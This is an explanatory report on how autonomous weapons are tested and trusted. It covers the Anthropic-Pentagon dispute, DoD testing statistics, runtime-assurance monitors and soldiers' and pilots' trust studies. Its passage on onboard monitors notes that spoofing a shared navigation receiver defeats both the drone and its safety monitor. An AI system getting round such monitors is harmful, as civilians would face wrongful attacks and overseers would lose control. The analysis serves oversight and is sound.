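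The point about training and updates would apply to almost any AI supplier, which helps explain why CCIA, a technology industry association, calls the ruling troubling for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,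 2026). In early December the court's decision was still pending and the designation remained in force.

Neither side has published test results that would show whether Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon. The dispute is mostly about who should decide that. Anthropic knows its model better than any customer, but it won't be on the battlefield and voters didn't choose it. The Pentagon is accountable to the public and has its own approval process for autonomous weapons, in which Michael's office takes part. But it also wants the weapons, so a supplier's warning is worth hearing even if giving it may help the supplier's reputation.

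The choice of supplier can be hard to reverse. Gupta reports that Pentagon users resisted giving up Claude because they estimated that recertifying systems without it could take 12 to 18 months. A designer who builds a weapon around one company's model therefore also commits the army to trusting that company for as long as it takes to replace the model.

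## What can testing show before a weapon is fielded?

Testing can show how often a weapon failed in the conditions that testers tried, and roughly where it begins to fail. Testers can't try every situation the weapon will encounter in war, so officials always approve it with some doubt about how it will perform. Good testing reduces that doubt and helps people identify the situations where it remains.

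Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that he could imagine AI determining what to hit. But he said people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). No amount of testing can establish that. Testers can establish that wrongful attacks are rarer than a stated figure under stated conditions, but even this takes more trials than most people expect.

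### What testers look for

The US Department of Defense (DoD) published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September 2025 to advise people who test these systems during development. It separates trust, which varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, which testers can measure more objectively. A trustworthy system must above all perform well. It must also be safe, secure and reliable, make sense to the people who work with it, and report problems it can't handle so that a human can take control.

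DoD wants testers to find out where a system works, where it fails and where its performance is still unknown. The unknowns are easy to leave out of a test report. Suppose the hypothetical drone that hunts armoured vehicles does well in tests over dry plains and badly in fog, but is never tested over snow. If the report doesn't mention snow, a commander in winter may assume the drone is approved for use over it.

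Testers have more to check when a weapon is autonomous. They need to know whether an autonomous drone can detect fog, for example, whereas in an ordinary aircraft the pilot can see the fog and turn back. DoD lists weather, terrain, passing traffic, enemy action and friendly forces among the conditions that vary, and estimates that they could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways.

Statisticians know how to choose a small set of tests from so many combinations. Suppose only ten conditions vary, such as the light, the wind and the type of vehicle, and each has three settings. That makes 59,049 combinations, but 27 well-chosen flights can include every pair of settings. If the drone always fails when the sun is low and the road is wet, at least one of those flights will reveal it. The flights may miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings combine, and they provide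 very little evidence about how often the drone fails.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires testing for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it. It calls for realistic developmental and operational tests, including a search for unanticipated behaviour, and for checks that the weapon can survive a cyberattack. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's AI with new data. The review by senior officials can be waived for urgent need, but the testing rules still apply.

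Testing must continue after a weapon is fielded. When engineers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work and must look for new "operating states". Suppose the drone could originally search, attack or return, and an update also lets it land and wait. Waiting is a new state and needs its own tests. If the update also changes how the drone moves between states, for example from waiting to attacking, the Pentagon's operational test office may order a new operational test of the whole system.

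The military service that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. For the drone, one such change could be local farmers starting to fit metal roofs to their tractors. Whoever does the monitoring needs good records of the original test conditions to recognize what has changed.

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but sets no pass mark. It leaves the Pentagon's research under secretary to oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. In its guidebook, DoD defends policies without fixed numbers because numbers become outdated as technology advances, and people start working to meet the target instead of the purpose behind it. That is a fair reason to keep a number out of a directive, but someone still has to choose one for each weapon so that its testers know when to stop.

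### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers fly the drone past a harmless vehicle *n* times and it never attacks. If its true rate of wrongful attack is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small rates ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, *n* tests in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

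| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrongful attacks that limit would allow in 5,000 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 500 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 |

The last column assumes that the drone meets one harmless vehicle on each launch. Even after 30 perfect demonstrations, the drone could still attack one harmless vehicle in ten. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. At 20 flights a day, that takes 1,500 days, or more than four years of daily testing. If the drone fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

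The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. A flight over an empty range doesn't test whether the drone spares tractors. A commander also needs to know the failure rate per mission, not just per vehicle. If the drone passes 20 harmless vehicles on each mission, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per vehicle becomes about 1 in 500 per mission.

DoD recommends Bayesian statistics, which let testers combine new results with what they already know. If a weapon needs 30,000 trials without a failure and earlier evidence counts as 20,000 of them, testers need only 10,000 more. This could save years, but people will disagree about how much the earlier evidence should count, and the weapon's maker has a reason to rate it highly.

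### Why real trials count for less

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use. Test flights are seldom either.

Suppose testers fly 300 trials a day for 100 days. Trials on the same day share the weather, the light and the vehicles parked on the range. If those shared conditions entirely decide the outcome, the testers effectively have 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.01%. Even with a modest correlation of 0.1 between trials on the same day, a standard rough correction shows that the 30,000 flights would give only as much information as about 970 independent trials, for a limit of roughly 0.3%.

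Test ranges also differ from battlefields. Safety rules keep civilians away, and the soldiers who play the enemy are not in real danger. A range usually has far more targets than a civilian road, which changes how often an alarm is right. Most importantly, a real enemy looks for the conditions in which the drone fails and recreates them. A failure that would occur by chance once in a million flights could occur on every flight within a week of the enemy discovering it.

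Test results can also go out of date. After an update, the results of the 30,000 flights apply to an older version of the drone. DoD warns of a more gradual problem in weapons that keep learning in service, called "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning eventually replaces nearly all of the original training. The danger is particularly high when everyday missions don't include rare but important situations. A drone that learned from six months of flights over empty desert could lose the ability to recognise a school bus, and its earlier test results would not show the loss.

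### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of flights while a real drone makes one. DoD advises testers to alternate between the two, roughly as follows:

1. Start with one part of the weapon, such as the camera and the software that detects targets, and run it through an enormous number of simulated scenes.
2. Find where it nearly always succeeds, where it nearly always fails, and where the result is uncertain.
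3. Fly the real system mainly in the uncertain conditions, since a flight with a predictable result teaches little.
4. If the flights contradict the simulation, correct the simulation and run it again.
5. Add more parts and repeat, until soldiers are using the complete weapon in realistic exercises.

Some useful tests fall between pure computer simulation and combat. Testers can run the software on the drone's actual flight computer to see whether it decides quickly enough, or fly a real drone against simulated threats. They can also simulate events they could never stage, such as a child running towards a tank during the drone's dive.

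DoD describes a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. A method can cover a huge number of situations only by simplifying them, while the most accurate tests cover few situations and cost a lot. A million simulated flights without a failure give an upper limit of 3 in a million on the failure rate, but only for the simulated world. If dust on the lens causes a wrongful attack once in 500 real flights and the programmers left dust out, the simulator will never show this failure. There is a 55% chance that 300 live flights would miss it too, and the testers could then truthfully report that the live flights had confirmed the simulation.

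A failure in simulation is more informative than a success because it gives engineers something specific to investigate. A success may only mean that the simulator's programmers overlooked the same thing as the weapon's designers. DoD recommends that the government own its simulators, to keep them separate from the developer's goals, and says that simulation should complement live tests, never replace them.

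### Trying to make the weapon fail

DoD's methods include boundary testing and adversarial testing, both designed to find failures. In a boundary test of the drone, testers might fly the same route every ten minutes through the evening. They might find that the drone recognises 99 in 100 vehicles half an hour before sunset but only 70 in 100 half an hour after. The commander could then give a simple order to land the drone by sunset.

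In an adversarial test, someone plays the enemy and tries to fool the drone, for example by attaching a drainpipe to a hay wagon to look like a gun barrel, or by parking a tank under a barn roof. DoD wants testers to probe for weaknesses systematically and throughout testing, because a patch that stops the drainpipe from fooling the drone may make it easier to fool in another way.

The rule of three doesn't apply to these tests, because testers deliberately choose difficult conditions. If the drone fails on 5 of 50 such flights, it won't necessarily fail on 10% of ordinary ones. Overestimating a weapon is more dangerous than underestimating it. DoD warns that testing only in ideal conditions leads people to overestimate a weapon, and a programme can create the same impression without lying if it averages a few hard flights with hundreds of easy ones. Testers should report the results of hard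 and easy flights separately.

### Limiting what the weapon may do

Engineers need less proof if they limit what the weapon can do while it operates. In *runtime assurance*, an onboard monitor tracks the autonomous software's actions and blocks unsafe ones. A small separate program could compare the drone's position with the commander's square and turn the drone back at the edge. According to DoD, officials can accept weaker evidence about the rest of the system if testers have validated such a monitor.

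Suppose the drone tries to leave its square on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000, and the monitor fails to stop it fewer than 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the drone escapes on fewer than one flight in a million. Testers can support each figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure, whereas showing one in a million directly would take 3 million. But the failures are not independent if the drone and its monitor use the same satellite-navigation receiver, because an enemy who feeds that receiver a false position defeats both at once.

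A monitor works best for limits that are simple to measure, such as place and time. It can't easily prevent an attack on a tractor mistaken for a tank, because it would have to distinguish the two itself, which the main software may have failed to do.

Officials can also limit the tasks a weapon is approved to perform. DoD's methods include *task-based certification*, which generally means approving a system for particular tasks rather than as a whole. The drone's certificate might allow it to patrol by day or night but to attack only by day and over open country, much as a pilot needs a separate rating to fly in cloud. The army can then use the drone for its approved tasks while engineers improve its other functions.

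Certifying each task separately can miss problems that arise when a weapon combines them. A drone might pass its tests for avoiding hills and for following tanks, but lose sight of a tank when it swerves around a hill and start following a tractor on the other side. The US Department of Defense warns that even testing the parts together may not reveal every such problem before the weapon operates in complex real environments.

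### An assurance case for the drone

No single method produces enough evidence to approve an autonomous weapon, so DoD tells testers to combine their results into one argument. An assurance case sets out that argument so that other people can attack it. For the drone, the main claim might be: *When a trained crew launches it by day over open country, fewer than 1 launch in 100 ends in an attack on a harmless vehicle.*

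The figures below are invented. Each limit comes from the rule of three.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Upper limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays in its square. | It never tried to leave in 300 flights. Testers then ordered it to leave 300 times, and the monitor always stopped it. | 1% × 1% = 0.01% |
| It spares harmless vehicles of the types tested. | It made 3,000 passes without a wrongful attack. A mission meets at most three such vehicles. | 3 × 0.1% = 0.3% |
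| Crews draw the square in the right place. | Crews made no mistakes in 600 map exercises. | 0.5% |
| The square contains only types of vehicle that the testers tried. | An intelligence report from three months ago supports this. | Unknown |

The first three limits add up to 0.81%, below the main claim's 1%. Adding them is crude but usually cautious, because the true rates are unlikely to all be at their limits. A sceptic could still object that the crews did their exercises at desks, and a tired crew in a moving vehicle may draw worse squares. Tate's criteria require people to use a system correctly in practice.

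The last sub-claim is the weakest. Suppose one square in ten contains a harmless vehicle of an untested type, and the drone attacks it half the time. That alone would add five percentage points to the rate of wrongful attacks, enough to defeat the argument. Ten thousand more passes over the same tractors wouldn't help. The army would need newer intelligence and a wider range of test vehicles, and perhaps a rule that someone must look at the square through another drone's camera before launch.

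The main advantage of writing the argument down is that readers can see what the conclusion depends on. Here, the table shows that it depends on a three-month-old report about farm traffic. A brochure for the same drone could truthfully report 3,000 passes without an error, without mentioning that report.

### What each person needs to know

The officials who certify the drone need the whole argument, including what remains unknown and who collected the evidence. Under the directive, they must verify that testing was realistic, accounted for enemy action, and was demanding enough given the harm an unintended attack could do. An overall failure rate is useful to them because their decision covers thousands of future launches.

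A commander decides about one launch, and an average over all conditions can mislead her. She needs to know which conditions the certificate covers and how to tell whether today's mission falls within them. For instance, "tested in wind up to 40 kilometres an hour" is useful because she can check it against the forecast. She also needs to hear about the three-month-old report, since she may know that refugees started using the road last week.

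Operators can often learn most from the flights that went wrong. Suppose that during the boundary tests at dusk, the outline the drone draws around a vehicle usually flickered before the drone chose the wrong target. An operator who knows this has a reason to press the stop button when the outline flickers, which he wouldn't have if he knew only the failure rate. Testers should make sure that crews see the failed flights too, even though programmes may prefer to show them the successful ones. DoD asks for controls and displays that give each kind of user enough information to do their job. Testers have to check this with the users themselves, because a soldier may not be able to read a screen that an engineer finds clear.

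### Who is left to check the tests

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, and the office gives the Pentagon and Congress an independent judgement of whether new weapons work. Under Directive 3000.09, it oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and directs much of the retesting after updates.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 30 civilian posts. He said that it did redundant work and that the cuts would save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025)). The office had previously had 126 posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Its contractor support was to end within seven days.

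The Government Accountability Office (GAO) then examined the effects for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the test office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, but unevenly. The land warfare team had fallen from 19 posts to 4 and regained only one. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation also abolished the directorate for emerging technologies.

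The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. More worrying, in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. Its staff warned that the services could use fast-track routes to avoid tests required by law. The directive's testing rules still apply to programmes the office doesn't oversee, but the people who want the weapon then have more say over whether the tests were good enough.

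Staff told GAO that they now handled more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. A tester who doesn't understand jamming may accept a drone trial in which the simulated enemy jammed the wrong frequency. GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight and raise the risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented faults.

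GAO found a risk, but no confirmed case of a weapon fielded with a hidden fault. It also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The test office says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because the cuts are recent and an office with fewer people will also find fewer faults. Robert Behler, who led the office in the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do its work, according to CBS News.

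A Senate committee's draft defence bill, approved in June 2026, would write the directive's review into law and make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon's budget request, however, would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The draft bill would also create a record of failures and near misses, which could be especially useful to testers. Near misses can reveal a danger that a count of wrongful attacks would miss, such as when a drone makes 3,000 flights without a wrongful attack but breaks off 12 dives on tractors at the last second.

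### The case for fielding weapons sooner

Slow testing can also kill people, because troops face more danger while they wait for new weapons. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which means accepting more doubt about new weapons to reduce that danger. Former defence officials acknowledged that shrinking the test office could get weapons to troops sooner, but at the risk of losing independent oversight (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

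Longer testing can lead to more deaths if it delays a weapon that saves lives. Suppose the drone would save two soldiers a month. At 20 flights a day, testers need 150 days to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and 1,500 days to show one below 1 in 10,000. Almost 90 soldiers whom the drone would have saved would die during the extra 1,350 days. Over 5,000 launches, the stricter standard would prevent at most four or five wrongful attacks. Each of those attacks could kill a busload of people who never agreed to the risk, and an enemy could make a rare fault common. But anyone who insists on the stricter standard should be able to explain why it is worth the wait.

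Hegseth has applied this thinking to counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 he told approving officials to count delay as a risk, accept test results from other parts of the government, and grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. These rules are sensible for counter-drone weapons, especially since a service may still repeat a safety review if a material change creates new risk. They would be harder to defend for a drone that attacks vehicles near villages and could hit a family by mistake.

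Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the Pentagon's effort to speed up autonomous weapons, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which ones it buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat supplies the real enemies and confusion that test ranges lack, but mistakes are hard to count there because many go undiscovered. If investigators discover only one wrongful attack in ten, 3,000 launches without a reported error put the upper limit on the rate of wrongful attacks at 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 if they discovered every one.

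Some testing delays are avoidable. A September 2026 Pentagon instruction links operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and deliver software (ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*). With that link, engineers could rerun a million simulated missions overnight after each update, although someone would still have to repeat the important live flights.

The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review. Testers who started in October 2026 and flew the drone 20 times a day could complete about 14,600 trials by the end of that fiscal year, enough to show a failure rate below roughly 1 in 4,900. At 100 flights a day, they could finish all 30,000 in ten months. An army can therefore finish testing sooner by paying for more ranges, test drones and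 people to check the results.

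## What happens to trust when soldiers train with the weapon, and can it be measured?

Training gives soldiers experience with a particular weapon, where before they had only a general opinion of machines. Researchers can measure parts of the resulting trust, but most of their measures don't show whether that trust is warranted. Nobody appears to have published an experiment showing that training with an autonomous weapon brings soldiers' trust closer to the weapon's trustworthiness.

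### Three ways to measure trust

Suppose a platoon trains for a week with the hypothetical drone that hunts armoured vehicles inside a marked square. A researcher could measure how much an operator trusts it by asking her, watching what she does, or recording how her body reacts. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed all three approaches and found weaknesses in each.

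Questionnaires are a cheap way to ask operators directly about their trust. But an operator has to stop work to fill one in, or answer later from memory. A single score can also miss changes over the day. If an operator's trust collapsed at noon, when the drone mistakenly chased a tractor, and recovered by evening, her evening score will look like that of someone who never had a doubt. Some researchers therefore ask every few minutes whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

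**Behaviour** includes whether she lets the drone carry on, takes over from it, or checks its camera picture first. Researchers can record all this without interrupting her, but behaviour has causes other than trust. A busy operator may leave the drone alone because she has no time to check it. Speed is also hard to interpret. Accepting the drone's advice quickly suggests trust, but so does reacting slowly to an alarm, because she may have stopped paying attention.

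**Bodily signals** include eye movements, heart rate, sweat and brain activity. Kohn and colleagues think eye tracking is the most useful of these, since people tend to look less often at a machine they trust. They advise against relying mainly on sweat or heart rate, which respond to stress of any kind. An operator's heart may race because she distrusts the drone or because she is under fire.

Kohn and colleagues recommend combining methods, as do Razin and Alexander. An operator might say that she trusts the drone but look at its camera picture every three seconds, and a researcher would have to record both to notice the mismatch.

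### What the questionnaires ask

The most widely cited questionnaire is a checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some are favourable, such as that the system is dependable, and others are unfavourable, such as that it is deceptive or that its actions will have a harmful outcome. Researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and then average all 12 to get a single score.

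Combining favourable and unfavourable answers into one score can mislead when the system is a weapon. Suppose a soldier thinks the drone is both dependable and dangerous, and gives 6 to all seven favourable statements and all five unfavourable ones. Unfavourable answers are reversed, so each of those 6s counts as a 2, and her score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12, or about 4.3. A soldier with no opinion who circles 4 every time scores 4.0. Their scores are almost the same, although the first soldier has strong views, which may be correct.

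Researchers disagree about whether distrust is the absence of trust or a separate attitude. At the Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) re-analysed earlier data on trust between humans and machines by dividing the items on a trust checklist into two groups. Kohn and colleagues report that the checklist is less sensitive than some other scales and may bias answers positively.

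The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, is newer and has nine statements. Some are about performance, such as whether the system performs consistently, and the rest are about understanding, such as whether the person understands the system's limitations. This separation helps a trainer, because a soldier who rates the drone's performance highly but admits that she doesn't understand its limits needs a different lesson from one who thinks it performs badly. But TOAST records only whether she thinks she understands the limits, so an overconfident operator will score well.

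Razin and Alexander count more than 60 questionnaires about trust in automation, robots and computers. The evidence that these questionnaires give consistent results, and that they measure trust at all, varies widely. Long ones can show why someone trusts a machine, but they tire people, who then give worse answers. Many researchers use none of the established questionnaires and write their own questions instead. Kohn and colleagues found that such questions were the most common measure, often a single item asking how much the person trusts the system. This makes studies hard to compare.

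Armed forces therefore need a way to choose among trust measures. Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, reviewed ten years of literature for measures that might suit military aviation. Research scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated how well each measure would fit their work. The review recommended 28 measures, recommended 23 more with caution, and rejected 6. These are judgements of suitability, and Ranes and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out how well the measures perform in operations.

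Most of these tools are also designed for one person and one machine. An infantry platoon has dozens of people, and a rifleman may trust a drone only because he trusts its operator. *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Krausman, Neubauer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a set of methods for measuring trust across whole teams.

### Why a high score can go with low reliance

An operator can trust a drone and still not use it if she trusts herself more. Suppose she thinks it identifies vehicles correctly 85% of the time and that she can do so 95% of the time from the video. She would give the drone a good score on a trust questionnaire and then do the job herself. Older experiments with automatic controllers found that people tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than themselves, which led researchers to measure both.

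Kohn and colleagues report that people rely more on themselves when more is at stake. The operator might launch the drone with practice rounds on a range but refuse to launch it near her own platoon, even though her opinion of how good it is hasn't changed.

People can also rely on a robot they distrust, like the soldier ordered to cross the street in front of one. Razin and Alexander describe experiments in which people in simulated emergencies followed robots into situations that would have been fatal, even when they did not trust the robot or think it competent.

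One way to connect trust with reliance is to ask whether a mistaken belief leads to the wrong choice. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presents a rule from the researchers Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada. Let *a* be the machine's real chance of doing a task correctly, *h* the person's chance of doing it correctly by hand, and *t* the person's estimate of *a*. Then

- the person over-trusts the machine if *t* > *h* > *a*
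- the person under-trusts the machine if *t* < *h* < *a*.

Suppose the operator correctly identifies 80% of vehicles herself. If the drone manages 70% and she thinks it manages 90%, she over-trusts it and will hand over a job that she does better. If the drone manages 95% and she thinks it manages 85%, she underestimates it, but this isn't under-trust under the rule because she will still be right to hand over the job.

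The rule is practical, but using it requires knowing *a* and *h*. Trainers can estimate both on a training range because they know what every vehicle is. In combat, both may change within minutes. The rule also treats all errors alike, but an operator might sensibly prefer her own 80% accuracy to the drone's 85% if the drone's mistakes were more likely to kill civilians.

### The US Army's study of 114 soldiers

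Existing trust questionnaires mostly come from studies of civilians, or of young military personnel with little soldiering experience. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey therefore set out to measure trust among soldiers using armed robots. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data at six increasingly realistic events. Most of the soldiers were infantry.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
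|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks with and without imagined robots |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones and watched them drop live munitions |
| Virtual battlefield | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| Mock battles | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them against an opposing force |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
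| Live fire | 24 | Trained with a bomb-dropping drone (18) or an armed four-legged robot (6) |

In the war game, a retired general led the soldiers through two missions, an attack and the seizure of a foothold. They played each mission without robots, then with four quadruped robots and five drones, all armed, which the Army might have in 2030, and then with twice as many of each, which it might have in 2040. They filled in questionnaires and talked in groups after each round. The game could show what soldiers hoped for and feared, but not how they would react to a real machine.

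The ten soldiers at the demonstration already had extensive experience with autonomous systems. Over two days they saw four drone systems, assembled and disassembled drones, and heard explanations of what had failed. They rated their trust after each demonstration. On the virtual battlefield, the researchers also measured how well the soldiers performed and how much they relied on the weapons, so they could compare the soldiers' stated trust with their behavior.

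The mock battles took place by day and night over three weeks, with simulated munitions. Eleven members of one platoon used an armed drone and answered trust questions at four points: before training, after training, after missions with their platoon, and after larger missions with their company. Asking at each stage is the right way to find out whether trust rises in the classroom and falls in the field. Researchers lived alongside the soldiers for a month and recorded them using audio recorders on the soldiers' uniforms and packs and cameras on the operators' chests. At the engineering event, which linked new sensors, weapons and vehicles through one network, soldiers answered trust questions before training, after training and after the exercises.

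The live-fire event came closest to an experiment on how failure affects trust. The researchers split the 18 drone users into three groups, which had different levels of success using the drone to drop training rounds on fixed targets. Comparing the groups could show how closely trust follows performance. But hardware failures interfered. All three drones broke, and the armed robot malfunctioned before it could fire live rounds at the planned targets. Soldiers who lost trust after that were probably right to. Their trust scores would reflect the machines' durability outdoors more than their ability to choose the right target.

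### Did the questionnaire measure trust?

The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire with help from a major and a sergeant first class at West Point. It asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier is paired with, in tasks where a mistake could be fatal. These included giving covering fire, protecting a flank, staying concealed and avoiding friendly fire. Soldiers answered on a scale from 1 to 5, marked statements true or false, and wrote short explanations.

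The researchers then checked the questionnaire with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If several questions all measure trust, a soldier who answers one favourably should usually answer the others favourably too. Using data from the mock battles, the engineering event and the virtual battlefield, they found four groups:

- whether the device works and follows the mission plan
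- whether it is negligent or dangerous
- how it compares with a soldier
- a puzzling group of favourable questions about trust whose answers ran in the opposite direction from the one expected.

Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. They suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a robot is accurate but unsafe can't express both views when asked whether it is "accurate and safe". The small sample may also have contributed to the problem, since the three events had 67 participants in total and statisticians often want a few hundred for this kind of analysis.

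The paper mainly describes methods, and it shows that researchers can follow soldiers through realistic training with armed robots. It gives no trust scores for any event and doesn't report whether trust rose or fell with training, because the team was still collecting and analysing its data. The team does not appear to have published the scores since.

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises some of what soldiers told the team in four separate questionnaires, answered at Army exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. The largest had 140 respondents and the smallest 10. Some soldiers said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify, target and attack. Soldiers generally welcomed the weapons as a way to increase a unit's power but did not regard them as teammates. Many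 of their worries were about batteries, weather and breakdowns, as with any other equipment.

In open-ended answers, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100%. But in a second survey, 22 soldiers said an AI would have to be only 70 to 80% confident, on average, before they acted on its report. The answers may not conflict, because the second survey covered every stage from finding a target to attacking it, and a soldier needs less certainty to look at something than to shoot it. Still, the difference shows how much the threshold soldiers give depends on what they are asked. The researchers want future surveys to ask about particular functions of a particular weapon, after soldiers have used it.

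Soldiers also wanted control. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) quotes one soldier's advice to engineers, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me," and lists kill switches and a clear display of the system's status among soldiers' requests.

### Pilots who let an AI fly

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has studied trust among pilots, who have more to lose in an experiment than soldiers in a simulator. In its Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, an AI flies the aircraft in a dogfight while the human pilot manages the wider battle. According to DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* page, the programme aims to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust.

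Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, a briefing by an Air Force colonel who had managed the programme, describes measuring trust by dividing a pilot's attention between the dogfight and a commander's task, and tracking the pilot's eyes through the helmet. A pilot who trusts the AI can concentrate on the task instead of repeatedly looking up to see what the aircraft is doing.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports a University of Iowa experiment with nine pilots and nine scenarios flown in real aircraft. The researchers recorded how often pilots switched the autonomy off, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working mentally. After comparing these measures with conventional questionnaires, they concluded that they could track indicators of trust during flight. They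 could not yet tell whether a pilot had the right amount of trust, because a pilot who ignores the autopilot shows the same eye movements whether he is sensibly relying on a good system or failing to notice a bad one.

According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Air Force test pilots flew many flights in Iowa's L-29 jets, whose cockpits have sensors that measure the pilot's bodily responses. Another trust study followed in simulators in January 2023. Later that year, DARPA planned to calibrate trust during flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that AI had first flown in December 2022. DARPA's account gives no figures for how much the pilots trusted the AI.

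How often pilots switch off the AI is a simple but ambiguous measure of trust. Javorsek proposes tracking hours per disengagement for combat aircraft, just as makers of self-driving cars track miles per disengagement, the distance a car travels before a human takes over. The figure rises when the AI improves, but also when pilots become complacent and stop intervening. Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the X-62A's dogfights. This is good evidence about the AI's flying on those days but weak evidence about trust, because safety pilots are there to watch for trouble and are not busy running a battle.

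Other researchers have tried to adjust pilots' trust while they fly. Taylor's company, SoarTech, built a virtual-reality cockpit that showed pilots the AI's assessment of whether it was winning, its estimated chance of victory in the next 30 seconds, and a warning of sharp turns. Pilots found the first display useful, though some wanted it only when the AI was losing. The chance of victory was hard to compute, and showing it would help only if the estimate was reliable, because pilots would otherwise have to judge how far to trust the estimate as well as the AI.

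In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention during live combat manoeuvres. An autonomous agent only appeared to be flying the aircraft. With the system on, pilots did better at their other tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. The better performance is encouraging, but the higher trust is an improvement only if pilots trusted the autonomy too little before.

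Letting people choose when to use automation may help more than explaining to them what it is doing. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 Army aviators did several computer tasks at once, some of which could be automated. In some sessions the aviators decided whether to hand over a task, and in others the system took it over automatically. Only some displays explained what the automation was doing and why. The researchers measured trust using TOAST, how much the aviators relied on the automation, and how long they looked at automated tasks.

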